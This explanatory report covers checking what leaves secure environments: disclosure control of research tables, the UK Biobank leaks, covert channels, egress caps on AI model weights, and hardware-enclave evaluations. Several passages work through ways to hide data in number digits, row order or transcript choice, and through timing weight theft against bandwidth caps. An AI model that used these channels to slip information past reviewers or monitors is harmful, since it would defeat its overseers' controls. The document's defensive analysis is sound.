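Neither researcher did anything wrong, and a checker who saw only one of the tables would have had no reason to stop its release. Landwehr's statue and caption posed the same problem. Checkers therefore have to judge releases together, including those from different projects.

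It is difficult to check by hand whether released tables can be combined to identify someone. A hundred tables form 4,950 pairs, and some disclosures appear only when three tables are combined. For example, suppose separate tables report 58 patients with depression, 31 men with depression, and 26 women with depression who have never had a transplant. No two of these figures isolate anyone, but all three together reveal that one woman with depression has had a transplant.

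Rounding gives only partial protection. If the practice rounded every count to the nearest five, two counts that differ by one would round to the same number four times in five. Here they would not, because 58 rounds to 60 and 57 rounds to 55. The true difference must then be between one and nine, so a neighbour who knows that the practice has only one transplant patient would still learn that the patient has depression.

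The Honest Broker Service tells researchers to make sure nobody can calculate small numbers from other tables in the request or from tables the service has already cleared. That is the right test, but a researcher may not know what other projects have released. The environment's staff can apply it better if they keep a searchable copy of every release.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Organisations disagree about how strictly to apply a minimum count. Under rules-based checking, a cell with nine people fails a threshold of 10 and nobody can make an exception. Under principles-based checking, the threshold is a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result reveals nothing confidential, the detail is important to the research, and the researcher rarely makes such requests. The checker can also refuse a table that meets the threshold, perhaps because the data are especially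 sensitive. Alves and Ritchie cite an informal poll in which 12 research centres split evenly between the two approaches.

They favour principles, arguing that any fixed threshold is a compromise between protecting people and letting useful results through. If researchers can request exceptions, the centre can set a high threshold and still release the harmless results that fall below it. More detailed rules do not solve the problem. Ritchie showed in earlier work how a clear 17-word rule grew to 47 words as it took in special cases, and then needed a specialist to interpret it.

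Alves and Ritchie's best example is Britain's Office for National Statistics, which developed the principles-based approach. They report that the office handled about 2,000 requests in 2010 with less than the equivalent of one full-time checker.

The best case for fixed rules is microdata.no, a Norwegian service that runs analyses without showing researchers the records. It checks every result automatically and blocks any that no rule covers. The initial threshold for tables was 1,000 observations, far stricter than a human checker would normally apply. Users still liked the service, apparently because they got an answer immediately and could try a different analysis.

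LISSY, a service for studying income and wealth data from many countries, applies simple rules automatically but can send a doubtful request to a person. It handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff.

Alves and Ritchie make a good case that rigid rules suit open-ended research badly. Their evidence that principles-based checking costs no more is weaker. Ritchie has long advocated the approach, their comparison of the Office for National Statistics with other European centres relies on conversations and presentations, and they acknowledge that a proper comparison would be hard to carry out. A dishonest researcher could also persuade a checker who has discretion. Fixed rules avoid this, but instant answers help an attacker in the same way as a guard that reports why it refused a transfer.

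### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

The names in Alves and Ritchie's title come from research on manufacturing, where managers sorted orders by predictability. The table shows how Alves and Ritchie apply the names to release requests. They estimated the percentages from their own experience.

| Type | Share of requests | Example | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A simple table with large counts, or regression coefficients | Apply simple rules and expect to release it |
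| Repeater | 10–20% | A graph, a set of linked tables, or a table with a count below the threshold | Judge it in context |
| Stranger | 1–2% | A type of statistic the team has not seen before | Ask an expert, then write a guideline |
| Alien | Not estimated | Individual records, quotations or video | Decide whether the environment should release such things at all |

Sorting requests this way saves expert time because experts ideally need to assess each unfamiliar kind of output, or "stranger", only once. The first time a team sees a heat map, for example, an expert might decide that it is low-risk and that later heat maps can be treated as routine outputs, or "runners". Researchers who know that runners are released sooner also have a reason to cooperate, such as by merging small groups before they submit a table.

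The weakness is that the categories mostly describe individual requests. Both transplant tables would be runners, so a centre that releases runners automatically would miss the disclosure unless it also compared them with earlier releases.

### What SACRO automates

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a free toolkit that automates much of the routine work on runners. A researcher using Python puts "acro" in front of a familiar command for making a table. The software then makes the table and tests each cell against the site's limits. The default settings include a minimum count of 10, at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, and the 90% rule for the two largest contributors. Versions for the languages R and Stata run the same tests.

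The researcher immediately sees which cells failed and why, and can merge categories, have the software hide the failing cells, or write a reason for an exception. The software requires a reason but cannot assess it, and accepts "Trust me, I'm a professor!" in a demonstration by Preen and colleagues.

A human checker then opens the results in a viewer that highlights failing cells in red, and approves or rejects each result. Preen and colleagues stress that a passing result has met only minimum checks and may still be unsafe. People also have to examine tables with negative or missing values, and types of output that the toolkit does not support.

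SACRO does not check for differencing. It tests each result as the researcher produces it, and comparing that result with others later would require much more information. Its developers are working on a way to flag possible differencing among results from a single session. That would help with one researcher's tables, but not with tables that two researchers release three months apart.

The developers' automated tests run more than 99% of the Python code, and they repeat the tests on Windows, macOS and Linux. Five British research environments, including OpenSAFELY, tried installing the software and commented on it from the point of view of researchers and checkers. This is good evidence that the software runs reliably and fits into real work. Preen and colleagues also claim that it reduces human error. This is plausible, since fatigue doesn't affect how software counts, but they do not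 report a trial comparing how many unsafe results checkers miss with and without it.

### Program code and free text

Researchers often need to take their program code out of the environment so that others can verify their work. The code may reveal details about individual patients, for example in a line that deletes patient 40213 because of an impossible birth date, or in a comment describing an unusual case. A Jupyter notebook, a popular format for code, also saves the results of each step, which may include rows of patient records.

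UoM Data Science Platforms' *Safe Outputs & Disclosure Control*, a guide to the skills that such environments need, recommends automated scans for passwords and access keys, a check for restricted data, and manual inspection where necessary. The Honest Broker Service accepts code in several languages but refuses file types that its staff cannot fully check, including JSON, a common format for structured data. The service does accept Jupyter notebooks, which are JSON files with a different extension and can contain saved results, so a checker needs to look at those results as well as the code.

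Some researchers accidentally included records from UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data from about 500,000 volunteers, when they published their code on GitHub. GeekWeek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci* summarises an investigation of these leaks by the *Guardian*, a British newspaper. One file contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, along with their sex and their month and year of birth. With one volunteer's permission, the journalists found a matching record using only the month and year of birth and details of a major operation. In the second half of 2025, UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests to remove data from GitHub.

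A code check at the exit could have caught such files if the researchers had been working inside a secure environment. But UK Biobank let researchers download data for years, and the check could not have helped with data they had already downloaded.

Free text is even harder to check, because a minimum count offers little protection when a sentence is about one person. A patient who says "I was the only vet on the island" has identified herself without giving her name. UK Biobank treats free text in clinical notes as indirectly identifying and does not supply it to researchers. Alves and Ritchie class quotations as "aliens", and an AI evaluator's transcripts would probably fall into the same category.

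### Trained models

A researcher may also want to take out a machine-learning model trained on the records, such as one that predicts strokes. Some model files include a copy of the records. The "nearest neighbours" method, for example, needs one because it predicts a patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in its training data.

A decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of questions, can reveal someone less directly. If one branch ends with a single woman aged 60 to 64 who has had a transplant, the prediction at the end of that branch is her diagnosis. A checker can deal with this by requiring at least 10 people at the end of every branch.

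A neural network can retain a lot of information, even though it has no branches or cells to count and nobody can read a patient's record by looking at its weights. A small network of a million four-byte weights has room for 64 yes-or-no facts about each of 500,000 people. That is the most it could hold, and an ordinary network would retain far less about most people, but it shows that a model's small size does not make it safe.

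One way to test a model is to attack it before release. A model's predictions often have higher confidence for people in its training data than for similar people who were not. If the confidence is 99% for the first group and 80% for the second, an outsider could often guess who was in the study. For a study of HIV patients, knowing that someone took part would be enough to reveal their diagnosis. If the attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable to a better one.

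SACRO's developers have a separate package, sacroml, for checking trained models, and they may add its results to the viewer. Preen and colleagues also point to the GRAIMATTER recommendations for releasing such models, which Jefferson and other researchers published in 2022. Where the research question allows it, a simpler solution is to keep the model inside the secure environment and release only a table of its accuracy.

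### The UK Biobank listings

From 2012, approved researchers could download UK Biobank's records, without names, to their own computers. The charity opened a cloud platform in 2021. In 2024 it made the platform the default and marked its own data files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their results. Their training and contract forbade taking records out, but according to the Oversight Committee report from UK Biobank (2026), no system checked whether a file of "results" contained volunteers' records.

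In March 2026, medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank's platform seemed to operate without output checking. On 14 April, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The charity found three such listings. Murray (2026) said in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

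UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people modified the records on the platform and then exported them. The lead researchers said that in two cases the person responsible was not registered on the project and had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Much of this account comes from the Chinese institutions involved, and the charity could not verify it independently. It also could not explain how volunteers' identifiers from one hospital's project came to appear in the second listing. The project behind the first listing had also downloaded data in earlier years, which makes it harder to establish how the listed data got out.

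Even a quick check would probably have caught a table with one row for each volunteer. UK Biobank was already planning an automated checking system, and had agreed in 2025 not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it was in place. Scale was the obstacle to checking by hand. UK Biobank says on its website that nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and that checking their files manually would take around 80 full-time staff. If each staff member works 150 hours a month, that is 2.4 hours per researcher per month. The estimate seems reasonable, since checking a single request twice, at half an hour each time, would take an hour.

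Eighty salaries would have been a large expense, but when UK Biobank suspended all access to the platform in April, it affected more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* set out a plan to reopen in phases from September. Researchers would be unable to download results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the phased reopening would include stricter vetting of researchers and institutions, and more active monitoring.

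SC Media reports that users will also need a second proof of identity to log in. This makes a stolen password less useful, but a colleague who lends out an account can share the login code too.

The Oversight Committee wrote that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once an output check is in place. That seems too confident. The people involved had already altered the records to get them past one control, and an insider who expects a check could disguise the records more carefully, for example by hiding them in the last digits of an ordinary-looking table of averages.

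## Hidden information and limits on how much may leave

A reviewer can approve a file and still release information they did not notice, because most files can vary in ways that a reader ignores. If a reviewer would accept any of N versions of a file, whoever picks the version can pass on up to log₂ N bits through that choice. For example, if the evaluator's table gives a score as 71.3842% and the reviewer cares only about the 71, any of the 10,000 values from 71.0000 to 71.9999 would pass. The last four digits can therefore carry about 13 bits. Those digits normally come from a division, but a compromised program could use them to encode other information.

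### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Even if the program's access to files and messages is blocked, it could encode data in the bill that the owner has to receive for its use. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry some information. The program could also vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program could measure the changes. Lampson called this a covert channel because the load is not meant to carry information.

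An AI developer that runs an evaluator's test program is like a customer who runs a service provider's program on private data. The program handles the developer's secrets, and the evaluator receives the table of scores it produces, just as the service provider receives the information needed to bill the customer.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into each remaining channel and having the operating system make the program conform, slowing it down if necessary. He recognised that this could be demanding. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information each covert channel could carry.

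The US Department of Defense applied this alternative in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a rating scheme first issued in 1983 and since superseded. Makers of systems in the more secure classes had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. A rate below one bit per second was considered acceptable in most settings. A rate above 100 bits per second was considered high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Where possible, the system also had to be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. The Pump's ceiling of 10 bits per second in the earlier example falls between the two main thresholds, but a rate that is harmless for model weights may still be far too high for an encryption key.

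### Removing the spare room

The defences against hidden information reduce the number of versions of a file that could leave. Rounding, for example, removes digits that the recipient does not need. A thousand scores from 0 to 100 with four decimal places can hold about 2.5 kilobytes of hidden data, and rounding them to whole numbers cuts this to about 0.8 kilobytes. The evaluator loses little precision, because a score based on 400 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. Putting the rows in alphabetical order also helps, since the order of 20 rows can carry 61 bits.

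Retyping suits the evaluator's six pages of notes, which a typist could copy in a little over an hour, but not the transcripts, which would take more than a century. Someone reads each page and types the words into a clean computer, leaving behind the file's properties, formatting and invisible characters. This also removes the line spacing that Landwehr warned about, which a scan would preserve. The author's choice of words could still carry a hidden message, and a typist who paraphrased to prevent this might change the meaning of a finding.

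Redrawing a chart, like retyping text, leaves less room for hidden information. An uncompressed colour picture with a million pixels holds about 3 megabytes, even if it shows only 20 points. The export desk can instead approve the 20 pairs of numbers, which need about 50 bytes, and have someone outside draw a new chart from them.

A fixed template limits what a report can carry, just as a guard's schema limits a position report. A form with 30 questions and four possible answers per question can carry no more than 60 bits, whatever software fills it in. The developer and the evaluator should agree on the form before the tests begin and leave out any box for "other comments", which would bring back most of the risk. Releasing every form at the same hour on Friday also prevents a program from signalling through when it finishes.

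These measures work only if compromised software cannot reach the computer that applies them. Even then, a malicious program could still hide a little information in the results, for example by reporting 72 instead of 71. Repeating the test might expose this, because the evaluator can see the falsified result. A reviewer also has to judge the visible content, because retyping it does not remove any trade secrets it contains.

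### Who chooses what leaves

An attacker who can choose which visible information is released, like the one who collected card digits four at a time, does not need to hide anything. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to deal with such attackers. Its principle is that untrusted parties should not influence what the system releases.

As before, s(m) is what an outsider who only watches observes when the secret is m. Write sₐ(m) for what they observe when they also carry out attack a. In simplified form, a system is robust if, for every pair of secrets m and n and every attack a that the outsider could carry out,

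s(m) = s(n) implies sₐ(m) = sₐ(n).

A system is robust if an outsider learns nothing extra by interfering with it. This definition does not require the release to be small or harmless. A system that publishes all its secrets is robust, because an attacker has nothing more to gain. A site therefore also needs a policy on what it may release.

Suppose the developer allows 20 of the 10,000 transcripts to leave. If the evaluator picks them, a dishonest evaluator can take the 20 that reveal most about the developer's methods. The evaluator could also encode about 205 bits in the choice of transcripts, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 20 items from 10,000. If the export desk draws the 20 at random, the evaluator can do neither. Even this release is not fully robust, because the evaluator still wrote the questions that produced the transcripts.

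Strict robustness would make an evaluation pointless, because the evaluators' job is to decide what to test. Myers, Zdancewic and Andrei Sabelfeld later relaxed the condition to allow endorsement, in which a trusted party examines and accepts untrusted input before it can affect a release. A reviewer at the export desk could endorse a selection rule, such as "the first failure in each category of test", before the tests run. The evaluator would then get more informative examples than a random draw, with less influence over which ones are chosen.

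The developer should not choose the 20 transcripts alone either. It may want to keep embarrassing failures inside the network, so an outsider who distrusts it has reason to object to it making the selection. A random draw that neither side controls protects both.

The model wrote the answers, so if the developer cannot rule out that someone has tampered with it, most of the transcripts' content comes from an untrusted source. Rounding does not apply to prose, and nobody can retype or read half a billion words, but the developer can still limit how many of them leave.

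### The arithmetic of a cap

An egress limit caps how much data may leave in a given time, and it works without anyone reading the data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

The least time needed to steal a model's weights through a capped link is

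T = W / C,

where W is the size of the weights and C is the maximum outbound rate. For 1 TB of weights, a cap of 1 MB per second gives about 12 days, and a cap of 10 KB per second gives about three years.

A developer can also set the cap by deciding how long a theft should take. If stealing 1 TB should take at least ten years, the cap has to be about 3.2 KB per second, or 270 MB a day. That is enough for about 45 million words of plain text, far more than a team of evaluators could write but too little for a popular public service.

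Compression lowers the number of bytes an attacker needs (Brown, Rivera et al., *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026), so W should be the size of the smallest useful copy.

Delay is valuable mainly because it gives the defender time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, which makes the thief's chance of finishing undetected

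(1 − p)ᵀ,

with T in days. If p is 1%, a 12-day theft succeeds about 89% of the time, and a three-year theft succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. The second figure is too optimistic, because real detection is not a fresh lottery every day. If the monitoring software cannot recognise the theft on the first day, it may also fail to do so on the thousandth.

A cap on the total amount of data that may leave is stronger than a cap on the rate. At 10 KB per second, 1 TB can eventually leave if nobody intervenes. If the developer lets a visiting evaluator export 5 GB in total and then closes the exit, a 1 TB file cannot leave during the visit, however long it lasts.

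The cap has to cover every exit, including discs. Forty 25 GB discs could carry out all 1 TB of the weights. At one disc a week, this would take 40 weeks and average about 41 KB per second, four times the rate of a link capped at 10 KB per second. The export desk should subtract each disc from the allowance it uses for the cable. It should count the disc's full capacity unless someone has checked everything on the disc, including any space outside the visible files.

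Busy systems are harder to protect with a cap on outgoing data. A service that sends customers a terabyte of text each day needs a limit at least that high. A thief who used the whole allowance could take 1 TB of weights in a day, though customers would probably notice that their replies had stopped. If legitimate traffic filled 80% of a 1 TB allowance and the thief used only the rest, the theft would take five days. A limit close to normal demand gives more protection but delays legitimate users whenever demand rises suddenly.

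### From a proposal to a company's controls

Protecting weights in this way attracted attention in 2024. That year the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers. Rinberg and colleagues cite it as one of the sources for egress limiting. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed setting upload limits on a developer's servers as low as customer demand permits. His argument depended on weights being far larger than most things that thieves steal from computers, such as emails or source code.

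In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted controls on the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these controls as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new security measures, many of which followed established practice. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. If monitoring detected unusual bandwidth use, security staff or software could block the traffic.

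Anthropic also reported that setting limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, whether or not it reached that goal, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. It presented the controls as preparation in case weights eventually have to move to air-gapped networks.

The controls were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic put them first among ten notable protections for its weights in a risk report. It wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the goal it set in 2025. These descriptions give no rate, so an outsider cannot calculate T. Anthropic intends the protections as a whole to guard against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel attack methods.

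According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's August report again listed egress limits among ten controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limits have exceptions, and an exception for one busy server could matter more than the limits on all the others.

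Anthropic has also built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose by working under extreme security, including air-gapped operation. It did not focus on the physical security a real version would need. It plans to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

### The cap in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, proposes a stricter form of the cap. It is named after RAND's Security Level 5, which describes protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable state attackers. The draft puts systems that directly use protected weights inside inner isolated networks called weight enclaves, and caps how much data may leave them.

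The rule appears under SC-7(10), a NIST control that requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test their defences at intervals they choose. The SL5 draft adds that hardware must limit the outbound rate, so that an attacker who takes over a server cannot change the limit, as with a diode. Each organisation sets its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long.

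Thiergart and colleagues state that this rule assumes protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls, which SC-7(10) does not specify. The assumption holds for the evaluator's files, because the 1 TB model is more than 300 times the size of the 3 GB of transcripts. It would fail for a 2 GB model, which could be sent out in less time than the transcripts.

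A cap on outgoing data could also fail to protect part of a large model. Developers sometimes adapt a model to a new task by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one common method, LoRA, the adjustment to a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights is made from two thin grids, each 4,096 by 16 for example. The original grid has about 16.8 million numbers and the adjustment has 131,072, or 128 times fewer. A thief who already had the original model would need only the add-on, and a cap chosen to protect the full weights might let it leave quickly.

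Organisations can work within a low cap more easily by sending out less data. The draft suggests keeping systems that need large volumes of data inside the weight enclave, combining results before they leave, or extracting only the necessary information. It also suggests removing a model's "thinking tokens", the working it writes before an answer. Removing them could conflict with an evaluation, because they may contain the evidence an evaluator needs.

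The draft requires that anything too large for the capped link be carried on encrypted physical media. It gives the speculative example of training one model at several sites, with staff carrying updates between them every day. If a drive is lost or stolen on the way, encryption protects the data unless whoever has the drive also has the key. But the cap on the link does not apply to drives, so the organisation would need to count and track them separately.

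A hardware cap protects better than monitoring alone because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for monitoring, including checks for unusual traffic and for data hidden in ordinary files. Without monitoring, a thief could keep sending out data within the cap for years.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

A developer can set a lower cap if useful answers need fewer bits. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested how few bits might be enough. They used Haiku and Opus, the small and large models in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family. Haiku tried to solve a problem, then wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution.

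Only the ten answers have to leave the protected network. Haiku runs outside, and an identical copy inside can reproduce its questions, so nobody needs to send them. Ten answers take ten bits, while Opus's full written replies to competition mathematics problems averaged 1,083 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 18,000 bits.

Ten answers from Opus recovered 23–72% of the gap between the models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The gap is the set of problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right, and the percentages are the share of these that Haiku then solved. However, Haiku also had a second chance to think about each problem. To measure how much that helped, Rinberg and colleagues ran a control in which Haiku, rather than Opus, answered Haiku's questions. The table compares the results of both setups, averaged over three trials.

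| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answered its own questions | Opus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
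| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The last three benchmarks are the harder ones. The control alone recovered about 19–67% on the easier benchmarks and 7–36% on the harder ones, so a second look explains most of the improvement. Across all 557 problems, Haiku solved about 19% by questioning itself and 21% with answers from Opus. The largest gain from Opus was nine percentage points, in geometry. The highest recovery rate, 72%, comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between trials.

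The transcripts of these exchanges support the same reading. In 31% of the problems that Haiku recovered, Opus had answered "yes" to every question. In another 37%, most answers were "yes" but one or two exposed a specific mistake, such as a misreading of "10 times more". When the method failed, Haiku had often checked each step of a wrong approach without asking whether the approach was right. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 helped only slightly and inconsistently.

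The experimenters also gave Opus the correct answer to consult, an advantage it would lack in ordinary use. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten bits can represent 1,024 different numbers, so Opus could have sent the answer itself. That would have recovered nearly every problem in that row instead of 7%.

Better questions might make the method more useful. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, recovery rose to 51.5% on short programs and 13.1% on the expert questions. But a copy of Haiku outside could not reproduce questions written by Opus, so the questions would have to be sent out too, which would take far more than ten bits.

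Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable models could be kept under the strictest output caps and give only yes-or-no answers, while a weaker model outside writes the full replies. The results so far only weakly support building this, because the weaker model would do almost as well by answering its own questions. The experiments also covered only problems with a definite answer, which evaluators' questions about a model's behaviour often lack.

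Ordinary compression seems more useful for the evaluator's transcripts. Rinberg and colleagues found that asking a model to rewrite its solution briefly roughly halved the bits needed to send it, but a rewritten transcript is poor evidence of what the tested model wrote. They also compressed chat replies without changing a word, using a language model to predict the text so that only the parts it predicted poorly needed many bits. With adapters trained on the right subjects, the compressed replies took up about a tenth of the space of the uncompressed tokens. If the evaluator's transcripts compressed similarly well, 3 GB would shrink to roughly 140 MB and cross a 10 KB per second link in about four hours instead of three and a half days.

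Compression has to come after the review, because reviewers can't read a compressed file. The computers at each end have to make exactly the same predictions, and a tiny numerical difference between them can make the rest of a file unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an adversary could use the same methods to get more proprietary information out under a cap.

### Secrets that fit on a page

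An egress limit protects weights because they are large. It gives almost no protection to a password, a training recipe or a dangerous laboratory protocol, any of which can fit on one page. The table shows how long different secrets take to leave at the two thresholds in the old American criteria and at the two caps used above, counting a page as 3,000 characters.

| Outbound rate | 256-bit key | One page of text | 1 TB of weights |
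|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 10 KB per second | 3 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 3 years |
| 1 MB per second | Under 0.1 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds | 12 days |

A leaked password could also weaken the cap, for instance by letting an attacker into a system with a higher limit. A training recipe might help a competitor build a similar model without stealing any weights. Transcripts from tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain a dangerous protocol, which would take up a tiny fraction of the 3 GB.

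Large collections of ordinary answers can be valuable too. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a competitor could use them to train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk abilities. If each transcript were 10 KB, a 10 KB per second link could carry 10,000 of them in under three hours.

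Lowering the cap further would not solve the problem of short secrets. If the developer set it so low that one page took a year to leave, the evaluator's six pages of notes would take six years.

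## Approving a computation before it runs

An evaluator who needs scores from 10,000 transcripts may be able to get them without exporting the transcripts. The evaluator and the developer can agree in advance on a program and the form of its output. The program then runs inside the isolated environment, where the secrets are, and only the agreed output leaves.

In the running example, the developer would read the 1,200-line test program instead of half a billion words. The agreement might allow the program to release only a thousand whole-number scores from 0 to 100. Those scores can carry only about 0.8 kilobytes, even if the program does something the developer overlooked. The two sides can also reuse the approval for a newer model next month, as long as the program and the form of its output stay the same.

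The drawback is that the reviewer has to predict what a program might release from data it has not yet processed, and the program's author may understand this much better than the reviewer does. An output checker, by contrast, can see a count of four in a finished table and stop the table. A developer can reduce the risk by also checking the program's output after it runs.

### Searching a private training dataset

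EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used both checks in a demonstration with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The evaluator wanted to know whether a language model's private training data contained information about certain biological agents. Because this was a demonstration, the agents were fairly harmless: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

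The evaluator first received mock data, with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on more than 200,000 documents and inspected the results. It then released a summary to the evaluator, but none of the documents.

The program looked for documents that used a search term unusually often compared with the rest of the collection. Its accuracy varied widely.

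| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. In a real evaluation, probably nobody would know, and an evaluator who learned only that the search had found nothing could not tell whether the dataset was clean or the search was poor. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure a program's accuracy on other data first. It also suggests that a developer might release a few documents to help the evaluator improve the search, which would again require reviewing text.

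The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised data. A dishonest developer could have run it on a cleaned copy of the data or invented the summary. EleutherAI left for future work the problem of proving that a developer was honest about the run.

### How a hardware enclave proves what it runs

A hardware enclave is a processor feature that runs code sealed off from the machine's owner and can prove which code ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it does this.

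1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the hardware enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the hardware enclave holds in memory. Other software on the machine, including the owner's, cannot read the contents. The chip destroys the key at shutdown.
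3. As the software loads, each layer computes a digest of the next layer before starting it. Changing one character of the software would change the digest.
4. The user sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the digests, the random number and a new public key created inside the hardware enclave. The random number proves that the report is not a copy of an old one.
5. The user checks the signature and compares the digests with those of the agreed software. If everything matches, the user encrypts the data so that only this hardware enclave can read it, and sends it.

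This process is called attestation. If the developer replaced the approved program with one that saved the evaluator's test questions to a disk, the digest would change and the evaluator would refuse to send the questions.

A digest is useful only if the user knows which software produces it. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file, and so the same digest. Users cannot check the chip's lowest-level software this way, because Intel and AMD keep it secret, so they have to trust the manufacturer for that part. In an air-gapped room, the evaluator would need to bring in the manufacturer's certificates and the expected digests beforehand.

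Attestation does not prove that the approved software is safe. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. The software therefore has to disable logins, keyboards and screens, and restrict outgoing messages.

It also does not by itself establish that the developer loaded the right model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have a commercial reason to submit a different version from the one it sells. To detect this, the program could compute a digest of the weights for the evaluator to compare with one from the public service. The public service would need attestation too, because otherwise the developer could report the same digest for both.

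### The PySyft pilot

PySyft is OpenMined's software for submitting, approving and running such programs. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

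In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had released the year before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

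The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, both with hardware enclave features. Under PySyft's procedure, one side starts the machine and can switch it off, but has no other special power. Each side checks the attestation, then uploads its code and private files. Nothing runs until both sides have approved the code, and they agree in advance who will receive the result. The table shows how this worked for the AVERI test.

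| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Model weights and the code that runs the model | Encrypted prompts |
| Approved | The computation | The computation, including code it could not fully inspect |
| Received | A confidential report from AVERI | The model's responses |
| Could not see | Prompts and responses | Model weights and part of Google's code |

According to the report by Trask and colleagues, AVERI decrypted the model's responses and its staff graded them. Complete answers must therefore have left the hardware enclave, although a diagram in the report shows only aggregate scores going to the evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of AI policy news, reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and that nobody published a safety score.

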